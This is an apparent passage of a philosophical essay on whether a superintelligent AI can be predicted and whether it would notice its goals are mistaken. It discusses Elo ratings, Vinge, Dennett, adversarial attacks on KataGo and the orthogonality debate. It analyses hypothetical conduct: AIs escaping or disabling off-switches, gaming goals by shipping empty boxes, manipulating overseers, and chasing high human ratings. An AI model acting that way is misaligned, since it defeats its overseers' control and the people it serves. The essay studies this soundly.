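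Such dates would be less certain than the existence of a threshold. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that measures of AI capability can rank two models but can't show how much better one is, because the size of the gaps on a scale like this depends on which S-shaped curve the researchers assumed. We need only the ranking to say that models above a certain point notice the switch, but we also need the size of the gaps to be meaningful if we want to predict when models will reach that point.

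The results might also fit no curve, for instance if finding the switch depended mainly on whether a model had seen the floor plan. A system might find it with a score far below the threshold for other systems. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can score low on its index even if they are very capable in their own domain. A program built only to find weaknesses in industrial control systems might rank below every leading chatbot and still be the first to find the switch.

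## What can be predicted about an agent from the fact that it is more intelligent than us?

Even without a single scale of intelligence, we can often say that one agent is better than another at something specific, such as chess. It is less clear what we can predict from this. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write a story about a greater-than-human mind. The editor's rejection letter began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed.

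The same puzzle arises with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts this claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence would play it no better than they do. A commenter points out that we could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its calculations on paper, but this would take far too long to be useful in a game. The principle is about what people can predict without a machine's help.

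### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that we can predict where a skilled agent will end up without predicting how it will get there. He imagines Kasparov playing chess against a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player, which lets him make the testable prediction that Kasparov will probably win. On this view, to call an agent skilled is to say that the outcomes it brings about will rank high by its own goals. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power is based on the same idea.

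A thought experiment from Arbital shows that this belief is more than a set of guesses about moves. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a decent chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you have probably missed something, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

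Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought he overstated the importance of this. A pinball takes an unpredictable path and reliably ends up in the hole at the bottom. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, although nobody can predict when it will next turn on the heating. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, added that we can't predict a single coin toss but can be confident that about half of many tosses will be heads.

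The coin is the easiest to set apart. In 100 tosses there is a 96% chance of getting between 40 and 60 heads because most possible sequences fall in that range, whereas so few sequences of moves beat a grandmaster that random moves would almost never win. The pinball reaches its target only because of how someone built the table, and it will get stuck if we block the hole. The thermostat is a better objection, because it does change what it does to keep the result the same, yet it isn't intelligent in any interesting sense. So we can predict the result because the system corrects for disturbances, and a more intelligent system can correct for more of them. For example, a person who wants a warm room can shut a window that someone has left open, which a thermostat can't do.

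### What a chess rating predicts

Chess ratings turn this kind of prediction into a number. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the formula that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for the expected score of player A against player B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the players' ratings, which depend on their past results. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If A has a rating of 2800 and B has a rating of 2400, the exponent is −1, so A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A might average that score over 100 games by winning 91 and losing 9, or by winning 82 and drawing 18.

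The formula doesn't include the position on the board, so it gives the same forecast whatever opening the players choose, and it can't be used to predict A's next move.

Elo forecasts are good but not perfect. The official table from FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, gives the stronger player an expected score of 92% when the gap is 400 points. In older data from ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, the stronger players scored 88.2% in 836 games with exactly that gap. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, reports that players rated between 2600 and 2799 scored 192 points out of 199, or 96.5%, against opponents rated below 2000, while the table gives an expected score of at least 98%. Even players with an enormous advantage in skill sometimes fail to win, which matters if a strategy depends on the result of one particular game.

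The formula also assumes that skill is transitive. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 above C, then A should score 0.99 against C. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an exception, a program trained to exploit KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any person. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs. Judged only by its results against KataGo, it would have seemed the best player in the world. Evidence that an agent is better than one opponent is therefore not always evidence that it is better than other opponents, including us.

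### Predicting an agent from its beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a related method in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which distinguishes three ways to predict a chess computer. From the physical stance, we trace the electricity through its circuits. From the design stance, we follow its program and assume that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, we ascribe information and goals to the computer and predict that it will do whatever is most rational given both. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex to predict in the first two ways, and that an opponent's best hope was to treat them rather like intelligent people.

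We use the intentional stance all the time. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese, and we don't need to know anything about its brain. Dennett claims only that we predict well by ascribing beliefs and desires to the mouse or the computer, not that either really has them.

Dennett's chess player predicts the computer's move by working out the best move and expecting the computer to make it. Dennett admits that this fails if the player "is not so good as" the computer at finding the best move, if several moves are equally good, or if the computer's design has a flaw. Yudkowsky's method, by contrast, predicts only the result, so it still works when the agent is far better than the person making the prediction.

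We can't use the intentional stance to show that an AI will realise something, because the stance assumes this from the start. Dennett argues that ascribing beliefs to a system is pointless unless we also suppose that it believes what follows from them, since otherwise it might do anything. He also observes that when such a prediction fails, we usually decide that the agent lacked information before we question its rationality. This is sensible with people we know to be fairly rational, but with a new kind of AI it can make us miss failures of rationality, which we should be looking for.

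### What both methods need

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He can be confident only if he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. If the friend is secretly taking him to a surprise party instead, the friend's skill as a driver makes it more likely that Yudkowsky will miss his flight.

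Dennett's method has the same requirements. We need to know the agent's goal and the domain it is acting in, and we need evidence of how skilled it is in that domain. The agent must also have no important options outside the domain. Chess meets all these requirements. The rules define the goal and the legal moves, thousands of past games show how good the players are, and nobody expects Kasparov to win by acting outside the game.

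The last condition is easy to overlook. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even a perfect player can only draw at noughts and crosses against a person who knows the basic strategy. He then imagines a program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The forecast of a draw was right about moves within the game, but the program could also act outside it.

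For an advanced AI acting in the world, all these conditions are in doubt. Its developers may not know what goal their training produced, its domain has no fixed list of moves, and there are no past games against human society as a whole from which to calculate a rating. We may still reasonably predict that the AI will get what it wants if it is better than people at a wide range of relevant skills. But unless we know what it wants, we can't say what the world will look like afterwards.

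### Options that we can't imagine

An agent is "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain if we can't think of every strategy it might use there. Within the game, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, but the novice can still be sure that it won't knock the board over.

A surprising move is not in itself a sign that an agent is more intelligent than we are. Yudkowsky points out that an AI may surprise us because it searches among possibilities that people find hard to handle, even if it is less competent overall. The program that beat KataGo fits this description.

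In the strong form, the agent uses facts that we don't know, and we wouldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even if we saw it. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the tenth century guessing how people in the twentieth cool a house. They might guess that people build it somewhere colder or divert a stream through the living room. They wouldn't think of an air conditioner, and even with an exact blueprint, they wouldn't see why it would work until they learned that the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure and that electricity can drive a compressor.

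If an AI is more intelligent than us, it is much harder to predict that it will be unable to do something. We can show that an agent can do something by finding one method that works, but to show that it can't, we have to rule out every method, including those that rely on facts we haven't discovered. So if we think for a week and can't see how an AI would get out of a computer, that is fairly weak evidence that it can't, especially if it can talk to people, since human psychology is complicated and we don't understand it well.

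We can still predict that a more intelligent agent won't be able to do some things, because these predictions depend on what we know about the world rather than on how many plans we can think of. We understand chemistry well enough to say that no agent will turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary chemicals. *Strong uncontainability* also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. If faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be even stranger that no aliens have come here, so their absence is weak evidence that even very advanced agents can't travel that fast.

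Our failure to prove something impossible also doesn't show that a superintelligence could do it. Not knowing a method is only weak evidence that none exists, but it gives us no reason to think there is one. In the tenth century, for example, nobody knew how to fly or how to bring back the long dead. People have since learned to fly, but nobody has yet brought back the long dead.

### "We can see it, so it will see it"

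The best argument for predicting that an AI will realise X is that we can see X and the AI is better than we are at problems of this kind.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent "efficient" relative to us in a domain if we can't systematically predict errors in its estimates or plans there. An efficient agent may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but we can't know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could use our reasoning to correct the figure. Likewise, its plan will achieve at least as much of what it wants as the best plan we can think of.

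Consider an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Someone claims that it will trade with us, which would get it a million paperclips, but we notice that it could get two million by taking over our factories. If the AI is efficient, we can predict that it won't trade, unless taking over the factories has a flaw that we missed or trading would yield more paperclips than we thought. We can't predict that it will take over the factories, since it may have a third plan that we haven't thought of. Whichever plan it chooses, it will expect at least as many paperclips from that plan as from the one we found.

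The metaphor in Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* is useful for testing hopeful predictions. The article warns that if we picture the AI as a mind, we may imagine persuading it that people are good trading partners. It suggests picturing a machine that checks how many paperclips would result from each possible action and picks the action that produces the most. Telling this machine about the benefits of trade changes nothing, because it has already counted them. The same test applies to frightening predictions. If the machine would get more paperclips by cooperating with us than by fighting us, it will cooperate.

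However, the floor follows from the definition of efficiency, so we still need evidence that a given AI is efficient. Arbital says that no such agents are known outside very limited domains. An ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient, because any move that looks like a mistake to them probably isn't one. But the entry doesn't make the same claim for a grandmaster with hours to think.

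One commenter tried to prove that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything, meaning that we could never predict an error in its estimates. The commenter argued that because it is better than us at every task, it could predict any error that we could, and would correct it. This argument works only if being better at a task means never missing anything that we would notice. Another commenter doubted that arguments about superintelligence need to assume something as strong as efficiency, and a defender of the concept conceded that they often don't.

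If we know only that the AI is better on average, we can guarantee less about what it can do. Suppose people can solve 60 of 100 problems and an AI can solve 90. Even if people can solve all 10 that the AI fails at, it still solves 50 of our 60, or 83%. An AI that solves 70 is still better than we are on average, but it might solve only half of the problems we can.

Abilities are uneven, so these gaps occur in practice. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied the weakness that the exploiting program had found in KataGo, which misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and the improved version never lost to the original attacker. But after some further training, the attacker won 92% of its games against that version with only a slightly different strategy. Tseng and colleagues also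 trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds, and a newly trained attacker still beat the final defender in 81% of games. The defenders were superhuman at Go and had seen many of these positions, but they still hadn't learned to handle them, which amateurs can easily learn to do.

Chess has similar cases. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes a position in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has only a king and four pawns. The queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. A person can see this in a minute or two, but the chess program Stockfish, which would easily beat that person in a normal game, evaluates the position as bad for White.

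KataGo isn't better than us at "problems of this kind" if the kind is judging rings of stones, so the inference depends heavily on how we choose the kind. We have plenty of evidence that the AI is better at a broad kind of problem, such as Go, but it may still miss X. The inference is safe if the kind is very narrow, but to know that the AI is better at noticing exactly this sort of thing, we would more or less have to check whether it notices X.

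The inference also fails if we are mistaken about X. For example, a beginner might predict that a chess program will capture a queen that looks free to take, but the program leaves it alone because taking it would allow checkmate in four moves. The more capable an AI is, the less likely it is to share our false beliefs. We are especially at risk of this error when X seems too obvious to need an argument.

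Finally, X may be true and not matter. If we notice a shortcut to the airport, a driver who knows a faster motorway has no reason to take the shortcut, or even to think about it. We can be confident of arriving at least as early as the shortcut would get us there, but not that the driver has noticed it. Similarly, a warehouse AI might never consider its off-switch and still do at least as well as it would by disabling it. The floor therefore gives little support to a strategy that requires the AI to have one particular insight.

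### Unpredictable means and unpredictable ends

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws a more pessimistic conclusion in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), which claims to prove that we can't precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than us, even if we know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

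The proof is a sound enough argument against predicting *every* decision without help, which is Vinge's puzzle again, but it doesn't rule out predicting many of them. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a piece, and anyone can predict a move when only one is legal. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance and that we can often predict outcomes without knowing the steps. He notes that Deep Blue's developers couldn't foresee its moves but knew it would try to win.

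So the proof concerns an agent's means. If we can't predict its ends, that is because we don't know its goals, which can also be true of a less intelligent system. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggested that we might even predict a good deal about the distant future by working out what the creators of a superintelligence will value. This depends on the creators managing to give it those values. Anyone who doubts that they will should doubt the forecast for that reason, rather than because the AI is so intelligent.

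Even if we can predict that an agent will reach its goal, it may do so by unacceptable means. A driver determined to catch a flight may speed past a school to get there, which a passenger who predicted only the arrival would not have foreseen. The more routes an agent can find to its goal, the less we can infer from the goal about how its actions will affect everyone else.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow from the proof alone, because we can sometimes guarantee that an agent will never do a certain thing without knowing what it will do instead. A chess program that chooses only from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, however well it plays and however little we understand its choices. We know this from its design, not from its intelligence. The programmer can produce that list because the rules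 of chess specify exactly which moves are legal, but nobody has written a list of everything that an AI could harmlessly do in the world.

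## Would a superintelligent AI realise that its goals are mistaken?

An AI's goals can differ from what its designers intended, or they can be morally wrong. Suppose the company that owns the warehouse AI wants its customers to receive their orders. If the AI sends out empty boxes to dispatch more parcels, its goal is not what its designers intended. If the company sells fake medicine and the AI delivers it as instructed, its goal is what its designers intended, but it is morally wrong. People who expect a superintelligent AI to notice and correct such mistakes need a different argument for each case.

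### Misunderstood instructions

In many stories about dangerous AI, a machine carries out a badly specified goal. For example, an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Yudkowsky, criticising a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, asked whether an AI trained to recognise smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. Hibbard replied that such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

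The AI researcher Richard Loosemore expanded this reply in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He argues that any AI able to act in the world would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its abstract concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers then tell it that the dopamine plan is nothing like what they meant by happiness, it has strong evidence that it has made a mistake. Loosemore thinks it could continue with the plan only if it treated its conclusions as beyond question, a rule he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". The AI would then know that it is fallible but act as if it weren't. He argues that no coherent intelligence could tolerate this contradiction, so even a badly designed AI would rewrite itself to take more account of context.

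He has also argued that an AI this confused would never become powerful, because if it can't tell happiness from a dopamine drip, it will presumably make equally bad mistakes about high voltages or which way to point a weapon.

Critics accused Loosemore of redefining "superintelligence" as "too intelligent to make this mistake", which would make his claim true by definition. He replied that if someone says a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, it isn't a verbal trick to answer that no sea slug could do that, because sea slugs are small and have soft mouths. This defence is fair because he names a specific ability, using context to catch one's own errors, which an AI would need for almost everything else it does.

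The usual reply to Loosemore's argument is that the AI would know what we meant and not care. His argument is about false beliefs, but the AI that sends out empty boxes may know that the engineers didn't want them. Its goal is to dispatch parcels, and what it learns about the engineers when they protest doesn't help it dispatch more. Similarly, people know that a taste for sugar helped our ancestors get enough calories, but still buy calorie-free sweeteners.

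Giving the AI the goal of doing what we mean may not avoid the problem, because somebody has to build that goal into an early version of the AI, which may not yet understand what we mean. By the time the AI could tell its programmers exactly what they should have written, it would already be acting on what they did write. It could also become better at writing software without understanding people well, because working out what people value is a different skill.

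Loosemore considers an AI with a separate program that checks its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had objected that such an AI might find it easier to rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check before acting would rewire them without asking first. This is a good question if the AI's goal is to get permission first, but a poor one if its goal is to make the programmers as satisfied as possible, because rewiring them would achieve that.

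Both sides accept that the AI's goal is not what its designers meant, and that a superintelligence could discover this. They disagree about whether the AI would care and whether the discovery would come early enough for the designers to use it.

The objection about timing is weaker than it used to be. It applies to an AI whose programmers write its goal by hand before it understands any language. Developers of language models first train a model on a vast amount of human writing and shape its behaviour afterwards, so the model has a fair idea of what "make people happy" means long before it could take over. Developers can draw on that understanding, but they still have to get the model to act on it. If they reward answers that people rate highly, the model may learn to aim for high ratings, and understanding people well would help it get high ratings for answers that don't deserve them.

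### Does the case for danger use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different problem, which concerns goals that are morally wrong. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human existence as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI could realistically arrive, and people would be unable to control it.
2. An agent with any level of intelligence could have any goals.
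3. Therefore, superintelligent AI is a threat to the existence of humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI would escape our control only if it had general intelligence, an ability like ours but greater. Programs already play Go far better than any person, but they aren't dangerous, because they can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to recognise that the world also contains computers, power supplies and opponents who could be bribed.

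Müller and Cannon describe this as moving between "frames", where a frame determines what an agent treats as relevant. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child can step further back and decide to let the child win.

The second premise, about goals, is plausible for instrumental intelligence, because an agent can search for good means to any given goal. It is less plausible for general intelligence. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so we might expect an AI with greater general intelligence to be able to do the same. The second premise is therefore doubtful if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, and the first premise is doubtful if it means instrumental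 intelligence throughout.

Even if any level of instrumental intelligence is compatible with any goal, we can't infer that the same is true of general intelligence, although general intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence. Similarly, people can hold any belief about the shape of the Earth however good they are at arithmetic. It doesn't follow that they can hold any such belief however well educated they are, although a general education includes arithmetic.

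Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary Go program with superhuman instrumental intelligence. They list thoughts that the standard argument allows it to have and others that the argument seems to rule out. These are some of them:

| Thoughts it is supposed to have | Thoughts it is supposed not to have |
|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off | Winning by playing better is more honourable than winning by bribery |
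| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent | It is better to keep a promise than to break it |
| More power would improve my chances | World domination could cause suffering and violate rights |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances | Some things are more important than winning at Go |

They ask why an AI that can work out what is relevant would stop short of realising that it should reflect on its goals. "The line seems to be arbitrary," they write. This is a good question for anyone who infers from intelligence alone that an AI will discover its off-switch, because the same inference seems to imply that it will make moral discoveries too.

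But the line looks less arbitrary if we separate facts from values. The thought that world domination could cause suffering states a fact, which any AI that understands people would know, so it belongs on the left. The other thoughts on the right judge the AI's conduct by a standard other than winning. With a wider frame, the AI would see more ways to win, and perhaps more facts about suffering, but this doesn't obviously give it a reason to adopt another standard.

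Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the standard argument. The first is to add that no goal is better than any other, so an AI that reflected on its goals would have nothing to discover. They object that people who warn about extinction would then have to admit that extinction is bad only according to their own ethics, and that nobody could discuss whether another ethics was better. The second is to suppose that the AI sees that its goals are wrong but has no motivation to change them. They think this might be possible but would need its own defence. They add that this repair would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary, since the AI could be dangerous however its intelligence and goals were related.

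They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI, although a very capable instrumental AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Judging a goal by the goal one already has

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the standard argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He starts from four ways an AI might keep a bad goal, all of which Müller and Cannon had mentioned. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect on them but not do so, reflect without revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones.

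Häggström rejects the idea that a superintelligent AI would be unable to reflect on its goals, because a superintelligence can by definition do what we can. He also rejects the idea that it would revise its goals but not act on the revised ones, because by an AI's goal he means whatever it acts towards. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and suspects that this depends on its design. His main argument is that it would rarely revise them.

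An AI needs a criterion to decide whether one goal is better than another, and while it is deciding, that criterion is its current goal. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. If it expects a billion paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from switching, it will keep its goal, however well it understands ecosystems.

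An AI may sometimes have reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and can read its code. The captor promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips forever if the paperclip maker rewrites its goal to ecosystem preservation. If the paperclip maker refuses, the captor will destroy it and any paperclips the captor finds. The paperclip maker will agree because this leads to more paperclips than refusing.

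Bostrom lists some exceptions, in which an agent might change its final goals. One agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trade with it. Another might drop part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision. Neither agent has discovered that its old goal was wrong. The closest case to this on Bostrom's list is an agent with the final goal of becoming, say, more compassionate, but its designers would have to give it that goal first.

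On Häggström's view, stepping outside the game of Go is just a good way to win at Go. The AI widens its frame when this helps it to win and has no reason to widen it further. This explains why its realisations would stop, and shows that Müller and Cannon are wrong to treat every change of frame as a sign that an agent can question its goals.

Häggström goes further and suggests that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can hardly think of any aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal. This is less convincing, because an ability that serves our present goals may also have other uses. Someone can use the same imagination to plan a career and to wonder whether she wants it.

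He also points out that by an "accessible" thought, Müller and Cannon might mean one that an agent can *consider* or one that it will *accept*. A superintelligence can consider any claim that we can, including the claim that killing everyone is bad. But it may not accept that claim, because intelligence also helps an agent to reject what is false. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad when the number of wins stays the same, and a very intelligent Go player will see that.

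Most people don't mean this by "bad", so Häggström tries out meanings that don't depend on the AI's goal, such as "breaks more of the Ten Commandments" or "reduces the total of pleasure minus suffering". A superintelligence could easily recognise that killing everyone is bad in these senses. But its goal is to win at Go, and it may give the Ten Commandments no more weight than the warehouse AI gives the engineers' complaints.

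The weakest part of Häggström's reply is his answer to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a paperclip-making AI couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are more valuable. Häggström said that an AI that did this never really had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal was something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He later admits that this has "a bit of circularity to it", because he assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of the theory he is defending.

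This problem is more serious than his wording suggests. If any AI that gives up a goal counts as never having had it as a final goal, then no AI could be a counterexample to the claim that final goals are stable. The claim also couldn't help us predict whether a particular AI will change its mind, since we could learn its final goal only by waiting to see whether it did.

### What a moral rescue would require

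An objective morality might still move the AI. Häggström thinks that this rescue would require three controversial philosophical claims to be true together:

- **Moral realism:** Some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes.
- **Knowability:** Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
- **Moral internalism, in a strong form:** An agent that knows what is right is compelled to do it.

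He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true but doesn't rule it out, and he concedes that most of his reasoning about goals would fail if it were. The three claims cover the assumptions about truth, access, ability and motivation, but not those about attention and timing. An AI might focus so completely on Go that it didn't consider ethics until it had turned the planet into computers.

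Internalism is usually a weaker claim than the one on this list. It says that whoever sincerely judges an act to be right has *some* motivation to do it, which other motives may outweigh. A smoker who sincerely thinks she ought to quit may still light another cigarette. An AI could likewise judge that it ought to spare us and have some motivation to do so, but have a stronger motivation to make paperclips.

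Internalism also allows for an AI that makes no moral judgements. If nobody can sincerely judge that an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it, then an AI without that motivation hasn't made the judgement, however accurately it can predict what moral philosophers would write. Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, also concludes that people who argue from realism and internalism that a superintelligence must be moral have misunderstood what internalism implies.

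The case that an AI could know moral truths is stronger. Some moral realists point out that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics, which it would discover by reasoning rather than detect with a sensor. They argue that it could discover that suffering is bad in the same way. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people have used them to reach moral conclusions that don't help with either. These realists add that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maker proves little, because we can also imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, even though we would expect someone with excellent general reasoning to accept it.

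Mistakes in mathematics tend to be easier to detect than mistakes about what to value, because they lead to contradictions or to bridges that fall down. An agent that values only paperclips need not contradict itself, and its plans don't fail because of what it values. If reasoning can only make a set of beliefs more coherent, two agents that start with different values may each reach a coherent view and never agree. Moral realists can reply that reasoning does more than this, and that by thinking about pain we can see that it is bad whoever feels it. But the people who report this insight have all felt pain, and most grew up among others who thought it was bad. An AI trained on human writing might share some of that background, but one that learned only from playing Go would not.

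Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is a difficult case for the realist prediction, although realists often cite him. If Parfit is right, the man's preference is irrational, but it isn't due to ignorance. He knows how much the pain will hurt and that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary label. The example supports the view that some preferences are irrational, but it gives us no reason to think that learning more would remove them.

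People's lives might provide some evidence about whether intelligence and good values go together. Dung notes that we would expect more intelligent people to be better at learning and reasoning in general, and so at moral learning and reasoning too. He also mentions an argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis and that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was perhaps the most striking exception.

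Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives examples on the other side. It describes Darwin as very humanitarian and Newton as vindictive, and lists a few scientists whose conduct was evil, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, a committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme.

Neither set of examples is a fair sample. Many leading scientists also had personal reasons to hate the Nazis, who drove them or their colleagues out of their jobs. Even if intelligence improved people's values, it might do so through sympathy and shame, which most people have and an AI may lack.

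### Hume, Kant and the orthogonality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers connects the question to a disagreement between Hume and Immanuel Kant. If Hume was right, values are independent of intelligence, and a superintelligent machine could have bad ones. If Kant was right, a more rational being has more insight into morality and is more strongly motivated to follow it. The Kantian view gives more reason for hope about what a superintelligence would want, but it also implies that we would have less power to choose its values.

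The orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view well but doesn't depend on it. Besides the agent whose standing desires override its moral beliefs, Bostrom describes two others that could exist even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. One is superb at prediction and planning but never acquires those beliefs, because it lacks some faculty it needs to grasp moral facts. The other has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires, but is still very good at steering events towards a goal.

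*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths are self-motivating, they would rule out many of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. This would be right if a high enough level of intelligence always included the ability to grasp those truths. Bostrom avoids the objection because his thesis is only about instrumental intelligence. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "intelligence" means, and Bostrom has a practical reason for his definition. A system could be very powerful without being fully rational in a philosopher's sense, and its skill at planning matters more for predicting what it will do than whether it deserves to be called rational.

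This reason would satisfy Müller and Cannon only if such a system could get out of control, which it probably could. To deceive people, acquire money and write software, an agent mostly needs to predict and plan across many subjects, and none of this obviously requires it to accept a moral claim. The system would have to understand how people think about morality to manipulate us well, but it could understand a moral belief without holding it, just as a historian can understand why people burned witches without approving of it.

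### Possible minds and likely minds

Armstrong thinks the original orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false", so he defends a narrower version. An agent whose goal is to become much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function as an intelligent agent. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use. He claims that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other goal.

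One of his arguments is about an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose we connect it to an AI of human ability whose goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach. This AI thinks of several plans, asks the oracle what each would lead to, and picks the one that would get the most grains counted. Together, the two make up a superintelligent system with the goal of counting sand. Anyone who denies that such a system could exist has to say that nobody could build an oracle, or that an oracle would stop giving accurate answers when the wrong sort of agent asked. Replying that a sufficiently intelligent oracle would care how people used its answers assumes the link between intelligence and morality that is in dispute.

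Armstrong also considers the view that all superintelligences designed by people would converge on a few goals. This implies that almost all designers would fail to stop their AI's goals from drifting, even if they had been warned and tried to prevent it. He adds that if designers can't make an AI keep the goals they chose, its goals could scatter as easily as converge. He finds it more plausible that a superintelligence designed by people couldn't have certain kinds of goal. That would refute a strict orthogonality thesis, but it wouldn't show that the remaining goals were good.

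These arguments are fairly convincing about what is possible, but much less so about what is likely. Discussions of AI risk often infer the second from the first. Someone could bake a cake with any amount of salt, but we can't infer that half the cakes on sale are inedible, because bakers taste their cakes and want people to buy them. Similarly, a superintelligence that cares only about sand may be possible, but hardly anybody is trying to build one.

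The word "orthogonal" encourages readers to confuse a claim about which goals are possible with one about which are likely, because it can suggest that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated. Armstrong's wording is ambiguous too. He says at one point that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. This could mean that it rules out very few goals, which he argues for, or that it makes no goals much more likely than others, which he doesn't establish. But he also says that the thesis is mainly useful as a warning to designers that intelligence won't guarantee good goals, and the claim about possibility is enough to support that warning.

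How likely bad goals are depends on how people build the AI. Bostrom thought it would be technically easier to make an AI that cares about calculating pi than one with human values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal themselves, since pi is easy to define. It is much less clear for systems that learn from human writing and from people's judgements of their answers, because that training material is full of human concerns. However, a system could learn about human values without acquiring them.

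Intelligence could also lead to good behaviour without any moral discovery. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three reasons an AI might treat people well: doing so serves its other goals, it has a lasting benevolent disposition, or it values human welfare for its own sake. They judge that these are insufficient, or unlikely to arise in a very intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately bring them about. If they are right, whether an AI behaves well depends more on its designers' work than on its level of intelligence.

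### Do real AI systems have final goals?

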